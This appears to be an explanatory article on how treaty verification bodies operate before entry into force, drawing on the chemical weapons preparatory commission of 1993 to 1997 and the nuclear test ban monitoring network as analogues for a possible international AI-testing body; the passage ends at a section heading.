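# Verification bodies that start work before their treaty is in force

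## What happens between signing a treaty and its entry into force

A verification body is an international organization that checks whether states comply with a treaty. Its staff may inspect factories, run monitoring stations or analyse samples. Such a body usually draws its powers from the treaty itself, but states have often set these bodies to work years before the treaty took effect. The inspectorate for the worldwide ban on chemical weapons hired and trained staff before the ban took effect. For more than twenty years, a secretariat in Vienna has distributed data from stations that detect nuclear explosions, although the treaty that provides for them has never taken effect. Several governments now test advanced AI models, but no treaty provides for an international body to do so. The older cases are the closest evidence of how much such a body could do without a treaty.

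### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Once negotiators agree on the text of a treaty among many states, a conference or the UN General Assembly adopts it, and governments sign. Signing most arms control treaties does not yet bind a country. The country becomes a signatory state, and its government signals that it intends to seek approval at home, usually from parliament. The state then ratifies the treaty, accepting it as binding, usually by handing a formal document to the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. Ratification can fail. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996, but the Senate refused its consent in 1999, and the country remains a signatory state.

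A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force, and the date depends on a condition that the negotiators wrote into the text. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. If the negotiators set no condition, Article 24 requires the consent of every state that took part in the negotiation. The convention calls a state that has ratified a treaty a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" only once it is. By these definitions, the CTBT had 179 contracting states and no parties in 2026.

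The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, opened for signature in January 1993. It was to enter into force 180 days after any sixty-five states had ratified it. The sixty-fifth ratification came at the end of October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, a little over four years after the first signatures.

The CTBT has the same waiting period of 180 days, but the condition that starts it is much harder to meet: all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 must ratify. Aust, Asada and colleagues (2008), in *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, describe these as states with nuclear power or research reactors. When they wrote, nine of the 44 had not ratified. Indonesia has since done so, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the count is again nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the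 United States have signed but have no ratification in place, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, doubts that the treaty will ever get the ratifications it needs.

If a treaty enters into force after a set number of ratifications, no single government can block it, but it may start without the states whose weapons prompted it. If every state on a list must ratify first, the important states are all in from the first day, but each of them has a veto. The choice also determines how long an interim body must operate. The one for chemical weapons lasted four years. The one for the nuclear test ban, in Vienna, has lasted nearly thirty, and nobody knows when its work will end.

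### What the law requires in the meantime

Long gaps between signature and entry into force are not unusual. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, entered into force only in 1994. Three provisions of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties govern this period, and they differ considerably in what they require of states.

Under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, some of a treaty's clauses apply from the day its text is adopted. Otherwise there would be no rule under which a state could ratify. These clauses cover ratification, reservations (the exceptions a state declares for itself), the depositary's duties, the date of entry into force and other matters that necessarily arise before that date. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, noted in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties*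 (2021) that they apply automatically, with no further agreement. An inspectorate gains nothing from the article, because no inspection is needed to bring a treaty into force.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A state that has ratified has the same obligation until the treaty takes effect, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The obligation is also customary law, so it binds states outside the Convention too.

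The threshold for a breach is high, however. Rydberg explains that a signatory need not comply with the treaty's provisions and must only avoid defeating its purpose. The textbook examples are drastic acts committed while ratification is pending, such as building fortifications in a border zone that the state has promised to demilitarise, or disposing of all the public property in a territory it has agreed to cede. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has ever found a breach of Article 18 itself.

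Lawyers disagree about how much Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires of states that have signed a weapons treaty not yet in force. Rydberg cites an argument by A. Michie, a writer on arms control law, that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions, including those on developing and producing the weapons, even before it entered into force in 1997. By the same reasoning, a signatory of the CTBT could not carry out a nuclear test. That would be a substantial duty, but only a duty to abstain. Article 18 does not require any state to admit an inspector, declare a stockpile or send data.

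Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states agree to apply a treaty provisionally, which means carrying out some or all of its obligations before it enters into force. They can make this agreement in the treaty itself, in a separate treaty or in a resolution of the negotiating conference. The International Law Commission lists urgency and the wish to build trust among the reasons for provisional application. Unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise, a state that applies a treaty provisionally is legally bound to carry it out in good faith and is responsible for any breach. The commission also mentions that treaty monitoring mechanisms may operate during provisional application.

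The main weakness of provisional application is how easily states can leave it. A state can normally do so by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, and the International Law Commission declined to add a notice period to its guidelines. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy trade and investment, in 1994 and applied it provisionally. It later gave notice, and provisional application ended in October 2009. States evidently prefer this flexibility. When the United Nations General Assembly welcomed the commission's guide in 2021, it stressed the "essentially voluntary and optional nature" of provisional application.

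### Commissions, obligations and equipment

Provisional application is easy to confuse with the work of a preparatory commission and the provisional operation of equipment, which happen in the same period.

A preparatory commission is a temporary body of signatory states that builds the future treaty organization. Its staff, the provisional secretariat, draft manuals, train people, buy instruments and prepare the first conference of the States Parties. The signatories expect these staff to become the staff of the permanent organization. The signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention created such a commission by a resolution in Paris in January 1993. Members must fund a commission and cooperate with it because they set it up, but this does not oblige them to comply with the treaty.

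Provisional application concerns compliance with a treaty before it enters into force. In 2013 Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, before the convention had entered into force for Syria. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed the possibility. Yet neither the States Parties nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the convention, objected. The International Law Commission cites Syria as an example of provisional application, although its own test requires other states to accept such a declaration expressly, not merely fail to object. The case involved no preparatory commission, since the OPCW had already existed for sixteen years and only Syria's position under the convention changed early.

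Provisional operation means that technicians run monitoring or inspection equipment before the treaty enters into force. The CTBT's International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories, is a current example. The signatory states agreed in November 1996 to operate it provisionally "as necessary", in a text accompanying the UN General Assembly (1996) resolution on the treaty. A government can host a station and receive the network's data without any binding commitment to the test ban.

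Michie, as cited by Rydberg, argued that the Paris text amounted to an implied agreement to apply parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, since the OPCW would otherwise have had to do the same tasks itself. Aust and colleagues accept that one could argue the same for the CTBT, given the large powers of its commission. But these arguments concern an organization's functions, such as hiring, drafting and running stations, not the duty to open a site to inspectors. Aust and colleagues also hold that, in the strict formal sense, nobody can use the network to verify the CTBT until the treaty enters into force.

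Aust and colleagues considered whether the states that want the CTBT could agree to apply the rest of it among themselves, and saw complications without real benefits. The stations and the data centre belong to the commission, whose members include states that have not ratified but pay a substantial share of the costs. Those states would be unlikely to agree to transfer the assets to a smaller group. Willing states could promise to accept inspections, but the commission has no power to carry them out, so these states would have to pay for a second organization. Aust and colleagues also judged that Russia would not accept inspectors while the United States and China stayed outside.

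### Why states build early

Under either formula, the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last required ratification. That is too little time to recruit and train an inspectorate, agree on procedures and test instruments. Article IV of the CTBT also requires the verification system to be able to do its job at entry into force, so most of the hardware has to be in place before anyone knows the date.

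Construction is slow. According to Aust and colleagues, about 80 percent of the stations had been installed twelve years after the CTBT opened for signature. The commission had to conclude an agreement with each host state, often despite legal and financial obstacles, and sometimes had to wait for a ministry to assign a station a radio frequency. Procedures also take a long time to develop. Countries were still negotiating the manual for on-site inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect place to look for evidence, in 2008, and only a few had taken part.

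States also hope that a working verification system will persuade undecided states to join the treaty. According to Rydberg, the purposes of the chemical weapons commission included building trust in the system and making entry into force easier.

### What an interim body lacks

Before its treaty enters into force, a verification body can prepare inspections for years but has no right to carry one out. Under the CTBT, a State Party must request an inspection, and the Executive Council, a committee of 51 States Parties, must approve it. Until the treaty is in force, there are no States Parties and no council. This gap is serious. Seismometers can pick up a suspicious tremor, but Aust and colleagues point out that often only an inspection can establish whether a nuclear explosion took place.

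An interim body also has no right to find a violation. Unless states have agreed to apply the treaty provisionally, it does not yet bind them, so they cannot violate it. The staff can tell governments that something happened and where. Even once the treaty is in force, the States Parties, not the secretariat, would decide whether a state had violated it. Aust and colleagues also see a problem for the UN Security Council, which would need convincing evidence before it imposed sanctions and might be unable to get it without an inspection.

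Members of the CTBT commission pay assessed shares of its budget, but the penalty for default is mild. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of the request loses its vote until it does. Aust and colleagues reported that in 2008 some states were behind with their dues, and the United States was withholding the part of its share that went to developing on-site inspections. The commission could not afford to staff the data centre around the clock, and some members did not want it to. Some feared that governments would lose interest and the system would collapse if entry into force was long delayed. That has not happened so far, and about nine-tenths of the planned network now operates.

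Outside arms control, states have sometimes given interim bodies more to do. Civil aviation had a provisional organization under an Interim Agreement from 1945 to 1947. The 61 states that signed the constitution of the World Health Organization in July 1946 also set up an Interim Commission of 18 members, which took over the health work of the League of Nations and helped Egypt fight a cholera epidemic in 1947, before the constitution entered into force in April 1948. The preparatory commission for the International Seabed Authority, which met from 1983 to 1994, could also grant rights. Governments and companies had already spent heavily on exploring the deep seabed for minerals and did not want to wait for the law of the sea convention, so the negotiating conference empowered the commission to register "pioneer investors" and give each of them the exclusive right to explore an area of the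 ocean floor. India became the first in 1987, seven years before the convention was in force. States could agree on these rights far more easily than on a right to inspect, because the investors wanted them.

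## The chemical weapons inspectorate, 1993 to 1997

The preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention met from February 1993 to April 1997. When the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, 148 future inspectors had been in training for nearly four months. The OPCW began its first inspections in June.

According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states had to declare their chemical weapons and related facilities within 30 days of entry into force and destroy them within ten years. Inspectors had to check the declared stocks, monitor their destruction and visit civilian chemical plants. They also had to be ready for challenge inspections, which any State Party may request on another's territory and the inspected state may not refuse.

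### The Paris Resolution and the commission

The signatory states created the commission in the Paris resolution of 13 January 1993 and instructed it to prepare for the convention's implementation and for the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all the states bound by the convention. Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, counted 23 draft agreements, provisions and guidelines that the commission had to write for the conference, in addition to organizational and financial tasks. Daniel Feakes had worked at the OPCW, and Ian Kenyon had headed the commission's staff.

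Every signatory state was a member of the commission. By its first session, in The Hague, 137 states had signed the convention, and 92 of them took part. Membership eventually reached 162. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a review of the events of 1993, Stock saw the greatest challenge in having all the signatories negotiate the details of verification, after a relatively small group of countries had negotiated the convention in Geneva. He also feared that needlessly detailed talks about procedure would slow the work. The commission took every decision by consensus, so a single member could hold up any text.

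The plenary met sixteen times in four years and left most of the negotiation to two working groups. Working Group A dealt with the budget and administration, and Working Group B with verification and technical cooperation. Both set up groups of national experts on narrower subjects. Working Group B had about twenty, including ones on training, equipment, confidentiality and old chemical weapons. An expert group drafted a text, the working group reviewed it, and the plenary decided whether to adopt it. Many texts never reached that stage, and the working group merely "noted" them.

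The staff made up the Provisional Technical Secretariat, which had divisions for administration, external relations, legal affairs, technical cooperation and verification. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993), the members appointed Kenyon, from the United Kingdom, as Executive Secretary at the first session. He could hire most of the staff himself but had to submit senior appointments to the commission. The members agreed that if the Executive Secretary came from a developed country, the first Director-General of the OPCW should come from a developing one.

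Governments paid assessed shares based on the United Nations scale. The budget for the first three months was $1.8 million, more than half of it for conference services. The United States owed a quarter of the total, $453,023, and dozens of small states owed $181 each. Before they were billed, seven countries had given $1.1 million to a Dutch trust fund, including $500,000 from the United States. The Netherlands also provided an office building and meeting rooms for free.

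The OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* includes notes from 1993 in which two signatories, Viet Nam and Lithuania, declined to take part or to pay. In July 1994 the commission expressed concern that nearly half of its members had not yet paid their shares for 1993.

### Hiring and the count of ratifications

The commission had to decide when to hire inspectors without knowing when the treaty would enter into force. If it hired them too early, its members would pay them for years with nothing to inspect, but if it waited too long, states would declare their weapons before anyone was ready to check them.

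In autumn 1993 the members therefore divided the work and the money in two. A running budget paid for the secretariat's continuing tasks, and a start-up budget covered whatever the OPCW would need as soon as the convention took effect. The secretariat could begin spending the start-up budget on 16 July 1994 or on the day of the sixty-fifth ratification, whichever came later. From the sixty-fifth ratification, it would have the convention's 180-day waiting period to get ready.

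The July date was the earliest that the members could plan for. Counting 180 days from it leads to mid-January 1995, two years after the convention opened for signature, and Article XXI did not allow the convention to enter into force any sooner. The members approved a running budget of 34.4 million guilders and a start-up budget of 22.0 million for 1994, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1993) on its December session. Kenyon could not ask them to pay the start-up money before the sixty-fifth ratification. Some preparations could not wait that long, so the members asked him to keep them informed when he used the running budget for start-up work.

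Ratification was slow. At the end of 1993 only Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden had ratified. The count stood at 49 in March 1996, and Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification on 31 October 1996, so the convention took effect more than two years after the earliest possible date. In the meantime the members reviewed the start-up budget every year without releasing it. The commission's running budgets came to 115.5 million guilders over its lifetime, about $65 million at the exchange rate it used in early 1993. They were highest in 1994, when an early start still seemed possible, and had fallen by more than a quarter by 1996.

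Hungary's ratification released a start-up budget of 30.4 million guilders and raised the number of authorised posts from 123 to 229. According to the *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* for the OPCW (1997), the secretariat had filled 175 posts by 11 April 1997, less than three weeks before entry into force. In mid-April, 97 member states still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders, more than a third of the start-up budget.

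The rule spared the members two years of salaries for idle inspectors, but it squeezed the last preparations into six months. In that time the secretariat had to hire staff, start training the inspectors and move its verification division into larger premises, which it sublet from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had to do this with part of the money missing, but the delay gave the experts two more years to finish rules and test equipment. If the convention had taken effect in January 1995, the OPCW would have started without a confidentiality policy, detailed safety regulations or any official test of the laboratories it meant to use.

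### Training the inspectors

The members had begun to plan the training long before they could hire trainees. By December 1993 they had adopted three training modules, contract terms for candidates, and guidelines for sharing the costs between the secretariat and the member states. The programme, the General Training Scheme, relied partly on courses that governments offered. In April 1994 the commission adopted guidelines under which the secretariat could certify these courses.

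Inspectors also needed places to practise. The secretariat had offices and later a laboratory, but no weapons depots or chemical factories. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1996) on its March 1996 session records that the members authorised Kenyon to conclude a separate arrangement with each state that offered facilities for inspector training. This required no right of access under the convention, because each government could decide whether to receive trainees and on what terms. The United Kingdom also gave £60,000 for training in 1997.

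In January 1996, an expert group approved a draft letter of appointment and a secrecy agreement for the trainees. It also settled on three-year contracts as the general policy for OPCW staff. The commission later approved visa procedures so that inspectors could enter countries when needed. The 148 trainees started their specialised courses in early January 1997, about ten weeks after Hungary's ratification.

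Working Group B had agreed that full-time inspectors should form the core of the inspectorate, with temporary inspectors on call. It expected the heaviest workload just after entry into force, when inspectors would have to make initial visits to the declared sites. To keep this manageable, the group wanted them to begin with weapons sites and with facilities that handled the most dangerous chemicals. Inspectors could visit similar sites in the same region one after another, and temporary inspectors could take on work where confidentiality was less of a concern.

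### Equipment, safety and secrets

By April 1997 the secretariat had bought about 15,000 items of equipment, and the trainees were using three-quarters of them. Experts had described what each type had to do and written technical specifications for it. The secretariat checked products against these requirements before ordering, and several member states evaluated the major items.

This process exposed some shortcomings before inspectors had to rely on the equipment. One instrument used neutrons to examine sealed munitions and containers. The radiation that came back showed whether they contained elements such as phosphorus, sulphur, arsenic or chlorine, so nobody had to open them. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Commission* (1996) on its December 1996 session records that members noted the system still failed several key requirements and left the secretariat to deal with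 the problem.

Some governments worried that an instrument might reveal military or commercial secrets. The experts accepted infrared analysers for inspections of weapons storage and destruction and of old weapons. For any other use, they thought the analysers would probably need software that showed only whether a chemical was present. They also wanted an inspected state to be able to take note of whatever information the equipment collected, but this did not give the state a general right to stop inspectors from collecting or reporting it.

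Because working near chemical weapons is dangerous, the commission also approved a health and safety policy in April 1994 and detailed regulations in March 1996. Its members added a sentence to the policy to preserve the duty of States Parties to give inspectors access, presumably so that no government could use safety as a reason to keep them out. The commission wrote the regulations for the OPCW, which did not yet exist, but applied them to its own staff at once.

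It did the same with the confidentiality policy, which it adopted in July 1995. The OPCW would receive declarations about weapons stocks and its inspectors would enter private factories, so governments and companies wanted to know who could see the information. The policy set out how to classify information by sensitivity, how to release it and what to do after a suspected leak. The secretariat planned separate computer networks for confidential declarations and ordinary administration. But the members could not agree on whether national courts should be able to try an employee who had leaked secrets, once the Director-General had lifted that person's immunity. They also left compensation for victims of a leak unresolved.

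The commission had less success with model facility agreements. A facility agreement sets out how inspectors will work at a particular site. A model for each type of site would mean that the OPCW and a government did not have to negotiate every agreement from the beginning. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses except in weapons, Schedule 2 chemicals are important ingredients of weapons but have more commercial uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The experts still had the models for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites on their agenda in March 1996. A year later they had not finished a model for any of the three schedules, or for sites where states produced, stored or destroyed chemical weapons.

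### Testing the laboratories

If portable instruments cannot identify an inspector's sample, or a government disputes it, a laboratory has to analyse it, and states must be able to trust the result. In June 1993 a group of chemists recommended that the OPCW's own laboratory coordinate this work and that the OPCW regularly test a network of approved outside laboratories.

The commission wanted its laboratory to have a minimum capability by March 1994, but it did not formally open until September 1996, in a leased building in Rijswijk, near The Hague, that also held the equipment store. Eleven people worked there. Member states helped to build a reference database against which chemists could compare the chemical signature of an unknown substance. Experts evaluated these contributions before the commission accepted them, and in April 1997 the commission removed one type of data for four chemicals.

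In April 1994 the members agreed on three conditions for an outside laboratory wishing to analyse samples for the OPCW. It needed an internationally recognised quality assurance system and accreditation for the work in question, and it had to do well in regular proficiency tests, in which laboratories would analyse control samples from the OPCW. The members needed almost two more years to agree on the details. They adopted a document on how the tests would lead to certification in December 1994, the criteria for an acceptable performance in July 1995, and the rules for conducting the tests in March 1996.

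By December 1996 the members had a preliminary evaluation of the first official proficiency test, which led them to clarify what counted as confirmation by a second method. Many laboratories identify chemicals by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separates the substances in a sample and then measures the masses of their fragments. Quadrupole and ion trap instruments measure these masses in different ways, but the members noted that they should not count as different analytical techniques, so a laboratory that obtained the same answer from both had not confirmed it independently.

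They also agreed on rules for later tests. The secretariat had to announce the schedule at least two months ahead to previous participants and all member states, so that new laboratories could join. The proficiency tests came closer to real verification work than any of the commission's other preparations. They could take place before the treaty was in force because laboratories chose to take part and no government had to open a site to inspectors. But the tests could only show whether a laboratory was competent, and did not give it the right to receive a sample from a suspected weapons site.

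### Doubts about the first budget

The commission also had to draft the OPCW's first budget, which depended on how many weapons sites the inspectors would have to visit. When Hungary's ratification fixed the date of entry into force, the two states with the largest stocks, the United States and Russia, had not yet ratified.

In December 1996 several delegations warned that the assumptions behind the draft budget for 1997 might prove wrong. Kenyon said he was aware of the problem and proposed a draft with several options, from which the commission could choose at its last session, once the circumstances were clearer. The members agreed and asked him for a report on possible scenarios. They also decided to review which states with chemical weapons had ratified, with particular attention to Russia and the United States.

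The two countries' plans to inspect each other made the workload still harder to predict. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a bilateral agreement to destroy most of their chemical weapons under mutual inspection, but it never entered into force. The convention allowed the OPCW to rely on such inspections and only supplement them, and the commission had written guidelines for doing so. If the Director-General doubted that bilateral inspections were effective, he would first ask the states concerned for an explanation. If doubts remained, the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, could order full OPCW inspections.

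Without a bilateral agreement in force, the OPCW would have to do all the inspections itself rather than supplement American and Russian ones. A budget that counted on American and Russian inspectors would therefore have been too small if both countries joined, while a budget for full inspections would have been too large if neither did. The commission still did not know whether both would join when it held its last session in mid-April 1997, because the US Senate did not approve ratification until 24 April. It passed the 1997 programme and budget to the conference as an unresolved issue.

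### What the commission settled and what it left open

At this last session the commission adopted a final report with separate lists of resolved and unresolved issues. The table below gives examples from both.

| Subject | Agreed by April 1997 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Draft financial regulations, headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, visa procedures | First budget, staff regulations, distribution of the one-year seats on the Executive Council |
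| Weapons sites | Guidelines for inspecting destruction facilities, criteria for how often to inspect storage sites | Guidelines for inspecting production facilities, a numerical standard for complete destruction, the costs of verification |
| Old and abandoned weapons | The meaning of "buried" and "dumped at sea" | How to judge whether weapons made between 1925 and 1946 are still usable, rules for verifying abandoned weapons |
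| Chemical industry | Treatment of recycled Schedule 2 chemicals, inspection of plants that handle several kinds of chemicals | Low concentrations of listed chemicals, whether biological processes count as "production by synthesis", castor bean plants |
| Challenge inspections | Standard forms, signs that a state has abused the right to request one | Timing of the notification, costs in case of abuse |
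| Equipment and samples | Criteria for laboratories, checks on inspectors' equipment at the border | Final list of approved equipment, protection of samples on their way to a laboratory |

Feakes and Kenyon counted ten of the 23 drafts from the Paris Resolution as resolved and thirteen as unresolved. The commission had identified 46 further issues, and the first session of the conference settled only two of them.

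Some of the open items were technically difficult, but many would also determine who had to pay or what a state had to declare. Under the convention, a state must destroy any chemical weapons that it abandoned on another state's territory after 1925 without that state's consent, so the rules for abandoned weapons could be expensive for particular governments. Castor bean plants raised a similar question for industry, because castor beans contain ricin, a poison listed in Schedule 1. The members had not even agreed on how to read two clauses of the convention's definition of a chemical weapon.

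The consensus rule made such questions hard to settle. A government that disliked a proposal could withhold its agreement, and before entry into force this had little consequence for it because no inspection depended on the answer. The members agreed more easily on technical requirements that applied to everyone, such as the contents of a sampling kit. But they also agreed on parts of the procedure for challenge inspections, even though these are the most intrusive inspections in the convention.

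### The handover and the first inspections

The commission also had to plan its own dissolution. A draft protocol, which Working Group A approved in February 1997, would transfer the commission's assets, liabilities, contracts, records and functions to the OPCW and have a liquidator wind up the commission. The commission had also negotiated the headquarters agreement that would give the OPCW its legal status and immunities in the Netherlands. It asked the Dutch government to apply the agreement provisionally from the convention's entry into force, so that the OPCW would have legal protection while the conference considered the text.

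The Conference of the States Parties opened on 6 May 1997, a week after the convention entered into force. On 14 May it adopted a decision on transferring the commission's property, functions and recommendations, according to the OPCW's *Preparatory Commission Documents*, a list of the commission's papers. The permanent organization could now use the equipment, the laboratory and the draft rules.

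The commission's staff could move to the OPCW only if the Director-General recruited them, and the draft protocol provided for those he hired to keep their accrued benefits. Kenyon's appointment was to end 30 days after the Director-General took up his post. The OPCW also needed more people than the commission had employed, and according to Feakes and Kenyon it hired many extra staff while its first inspections were under way.

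States began to submit their declarations in May 1997, and inspections started in June. Feakes and Kenyon judged that, despite some 60 unresolved issues, the OPCW could do all its work from the first day, though it sometimes had to improvise. Kenyon was assessing his own work, but the dates support the main point, because an organization that began recruiting in May could not have sent out trained inspectors with tested equipment in June.

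Feakes and Kenyon tracked the unresolved issues until 2000, but cautioned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. They counted 36 issues from the Paris Resolution, a count that covers more than the 23 drafts. The conference had formally resolved 21 of these, 19 of them at its first session. The secretariat or the Executive Council had settled another 12 in practice, and three remained open. Of the 46 issues that the commission had added, the conference had resolved 12, another 10 had been settled in practice, and 24 were still open.

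Feakes and Kenyon found that some questions that the commission had spent years on without reaching consensus became fairly easy once inspectors and governments had practical experience. Others turned out not to need an answer. The secretariat often followed its own approach, and the States Parties tacitly accepted it. Feakes and Kenyon concluded that inspectors in the field were better placed to resolve some of the issues than diplomats in the preparatory phase.

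However, this way of working depended on the treaty being in force. After April 1997 a State Party had to admit inspectors even if some procedures were not yet agreed, so both sides had reason to find a workable solution. A preparatory commission cannot put the same pressure on its members. If the treaty had entered into force a decade later, the commission could have trained more inspectors and tested more laboratories, but it would have had no real inspections to learn from in that time.

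Problems that the commission had not foreseen also arose in practice. Most of the issues it had left unresolved concerned chemical weapons, but many of the new ones concerned the chemical industry. The United States did not submit its industry declaration during the first three years, and the other States Parties focused on how the OPCW chose industrial sites for inspection. Feakes and Kenyon doubted that all of these disputes would have arisen if the American declaration had come on time.

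## The nuclear test monitoring network and its data centre

The commission for the nuclear test ban has been doing part of its future job for decades, whereas the inspectors trained by the chemical weapons commission had nothing to inspect until their convention took effect. The test ban commission's International Monitoring System (IMS) records earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and other events every day, and it recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna processes the recordings and sends the results to the signatory states. The commission publishes as the CTBTO (Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization), although the permanent organization of that name will not exist until the treaty is in force.

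### The legal basis for running the network early

The signatory states created the commission in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) sets the rules it still works under. Paragraph 14 makes it responsible for developing and testing the IMS and the IDC and for operating them provisionally "as necessary" until they are formally commissioned. Paragraph 5 lets it spend its members' money on building and running both. Under paragraph 7 it has the standing of an international organization and can conclude agreements, which it needs to put instruments on a government's territory.

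The words "as necessary" set no clear limit, but Article IV of the treaty supports a broad reading because it requires the system to be working at entry into force. The commission must also report on the system's readiness to the first Conference of the States Parties. In CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2005), the staff inferred from Article IV that they and the commission had to build the system in good time. Hundreds of remote stations have to be run together to find out whether they work together, so the duty to have them ready by an unknown date has in practice allowed the commission to operate the network now. For on-site inspections, the resolution allows only preparations.

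The test ban commission can also make decisions more easily than the chemical weapons commission could. Its members should seek consensus, but if they fail, the chairman postpones the vote for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority can decide a matter of substance. A single government therefore cannot block a budget or a technical plan indefinitely.

The commission took over work that scientists had begun before the treaty existed. A group of experts at the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where states negotiated the treaty, had organized a voluntary exchange of seismic data called GSETT-3, with a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia. In April 1997, a month after the secretariat opened in Vienna, experts from more than 40 signatory states drew up the first construction plan. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) recommended surveying sites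 for 55 stations that year and buying equipment for 18 seismic stations and one hydroacoustic station, which records sound in the ocean. The experts estimated the remaining investment at $130 million to $140 million, and later annual costs at about $50 million for operations and $30 million to $40 million for verification staff.

### From site survey to data transmission

An infrasound station measures air pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear. The treaty's protocol already gives its approximate location, but a survey team first has to check whether the site is suitable. The team studies the terrain and the environment, and finds out whether there are roads, electricity and local technicians. Sometimes the protocol has the wrong coordinates or puts a station in an unrealistic place. The commission can correct these errors using the procedure in Article 79 of the Vienna Convention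 on the Law of Treaties, without waiting for entry into force and a formal amendment.

Workers then build shelters and fences, set up a power supply, and lay cables or put up antennas. The supplier, a local institution or a contractor installs four to eight pressure sensors, one to three kilometres apart. Analysts can work out which direction a wave came from by comparing when it reaches each sensor. The manufacturer trains the future operator on site.

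Once the equipment is in place, the commission counts the station as installed, and a testing phase begins. The commission certifies the station only when it meets all technical specifications and performance criteria. After certification, a local institution usually runs the station under a contract with the commission, following a manual that includes standards for that station. If new equipment significantly changes the station's performance, the commission must review the certification.

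The host government also has to formalise its cooperation in a facility agreement, which exempts the commission from taxes and customs duties and lets it maintain and upgrade the station. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 50 of the 89 host states have signed such an agreement or a similar arrangement, and 42 of these are in force. The commission has gone ahead with construction where agreements are missing. By 2005 it had formal agreements or interim exchanges of letters for 326 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, and Russia and Senegal were applying their agreements provisionally.

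A government can host stations without supporting the treaty's entry into force. China, which has not ratified, hosts IS16, the only station the commission newly certified in 2025. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification, as Chernenko noted when interviewing Robert Floyd, the commission's Executive Secretary, for the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

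The data travel to Vienna by satellite, mobile network, cable or internet. Because a host state might want to hide a test, the experts of 1997 recommended authenticating all data, partly with devices or software at the stations that would reveal tampering. They also wanted the IDC to check whether data from the same region were consistent. In 2025 the communications system carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day. It was available 96.6 percent of the time, below the target of 99.5 percent. CTBTO attributed most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at some stations. Without those stations, availability was 99.6 percent.

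### Size and cost of the network

The IMS combines four technologies because an underground explosion produces different signals from one in the ocean or the atmosphere. The table shows each part's progress as of the end of 2025.

| Type of station | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent to the IDC continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent when the IDC requests it | 120 | 110 |
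| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Low-frequency sound in the atmosphere | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at half of the stations, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |
| Total | | 321 | 293 |

The commission had certified 91 percent of the planned stations. Another eight were installed but not yet certified, two were under construction, and the commission was negotiating contracts for five. Work on the remaining 13 had not started. The commission had also certified 14 of the 16 laboratories that re-examine samples from radionuclide stations.

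Equipment to detect noble gases such as xenon has taken longer to set up. The plan provides for 40 systems, of which 32 were installed and 26 certified. These systems matter most for detecting underground tests, because gas can escape through cracks in the rock even when radioactive particles stay trapped.

Most of the construction took place in the first decade. By September 2005, about 209 stations were essentially installed and 130 were certified, and the secretariat expected to certify up to 35 more by the end of that year. It has certified only 163 more in the two decades since, about eight a year. Many of the missing stations depend on governments that have not agreed to build them or let the commission build them.

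Operating the network has become expensive. The commission's budget for 2025 was $81.5 million and €57.8 million, which it counts as $139.3 million at an exchange rate of one to one. The members approved the same total for 2026. One year's budget is more than twice the chemical weapons commission's combined running budgets for its entire lifetime, before adjusting for inflation. About 80 percent of the budget goes to verification, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. At the end of 2025 the secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts, including 103 in the data centre, 78 in the division for the monitoring network and 33 who prepared on-site inspections.

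### From a tremor to a bulletin

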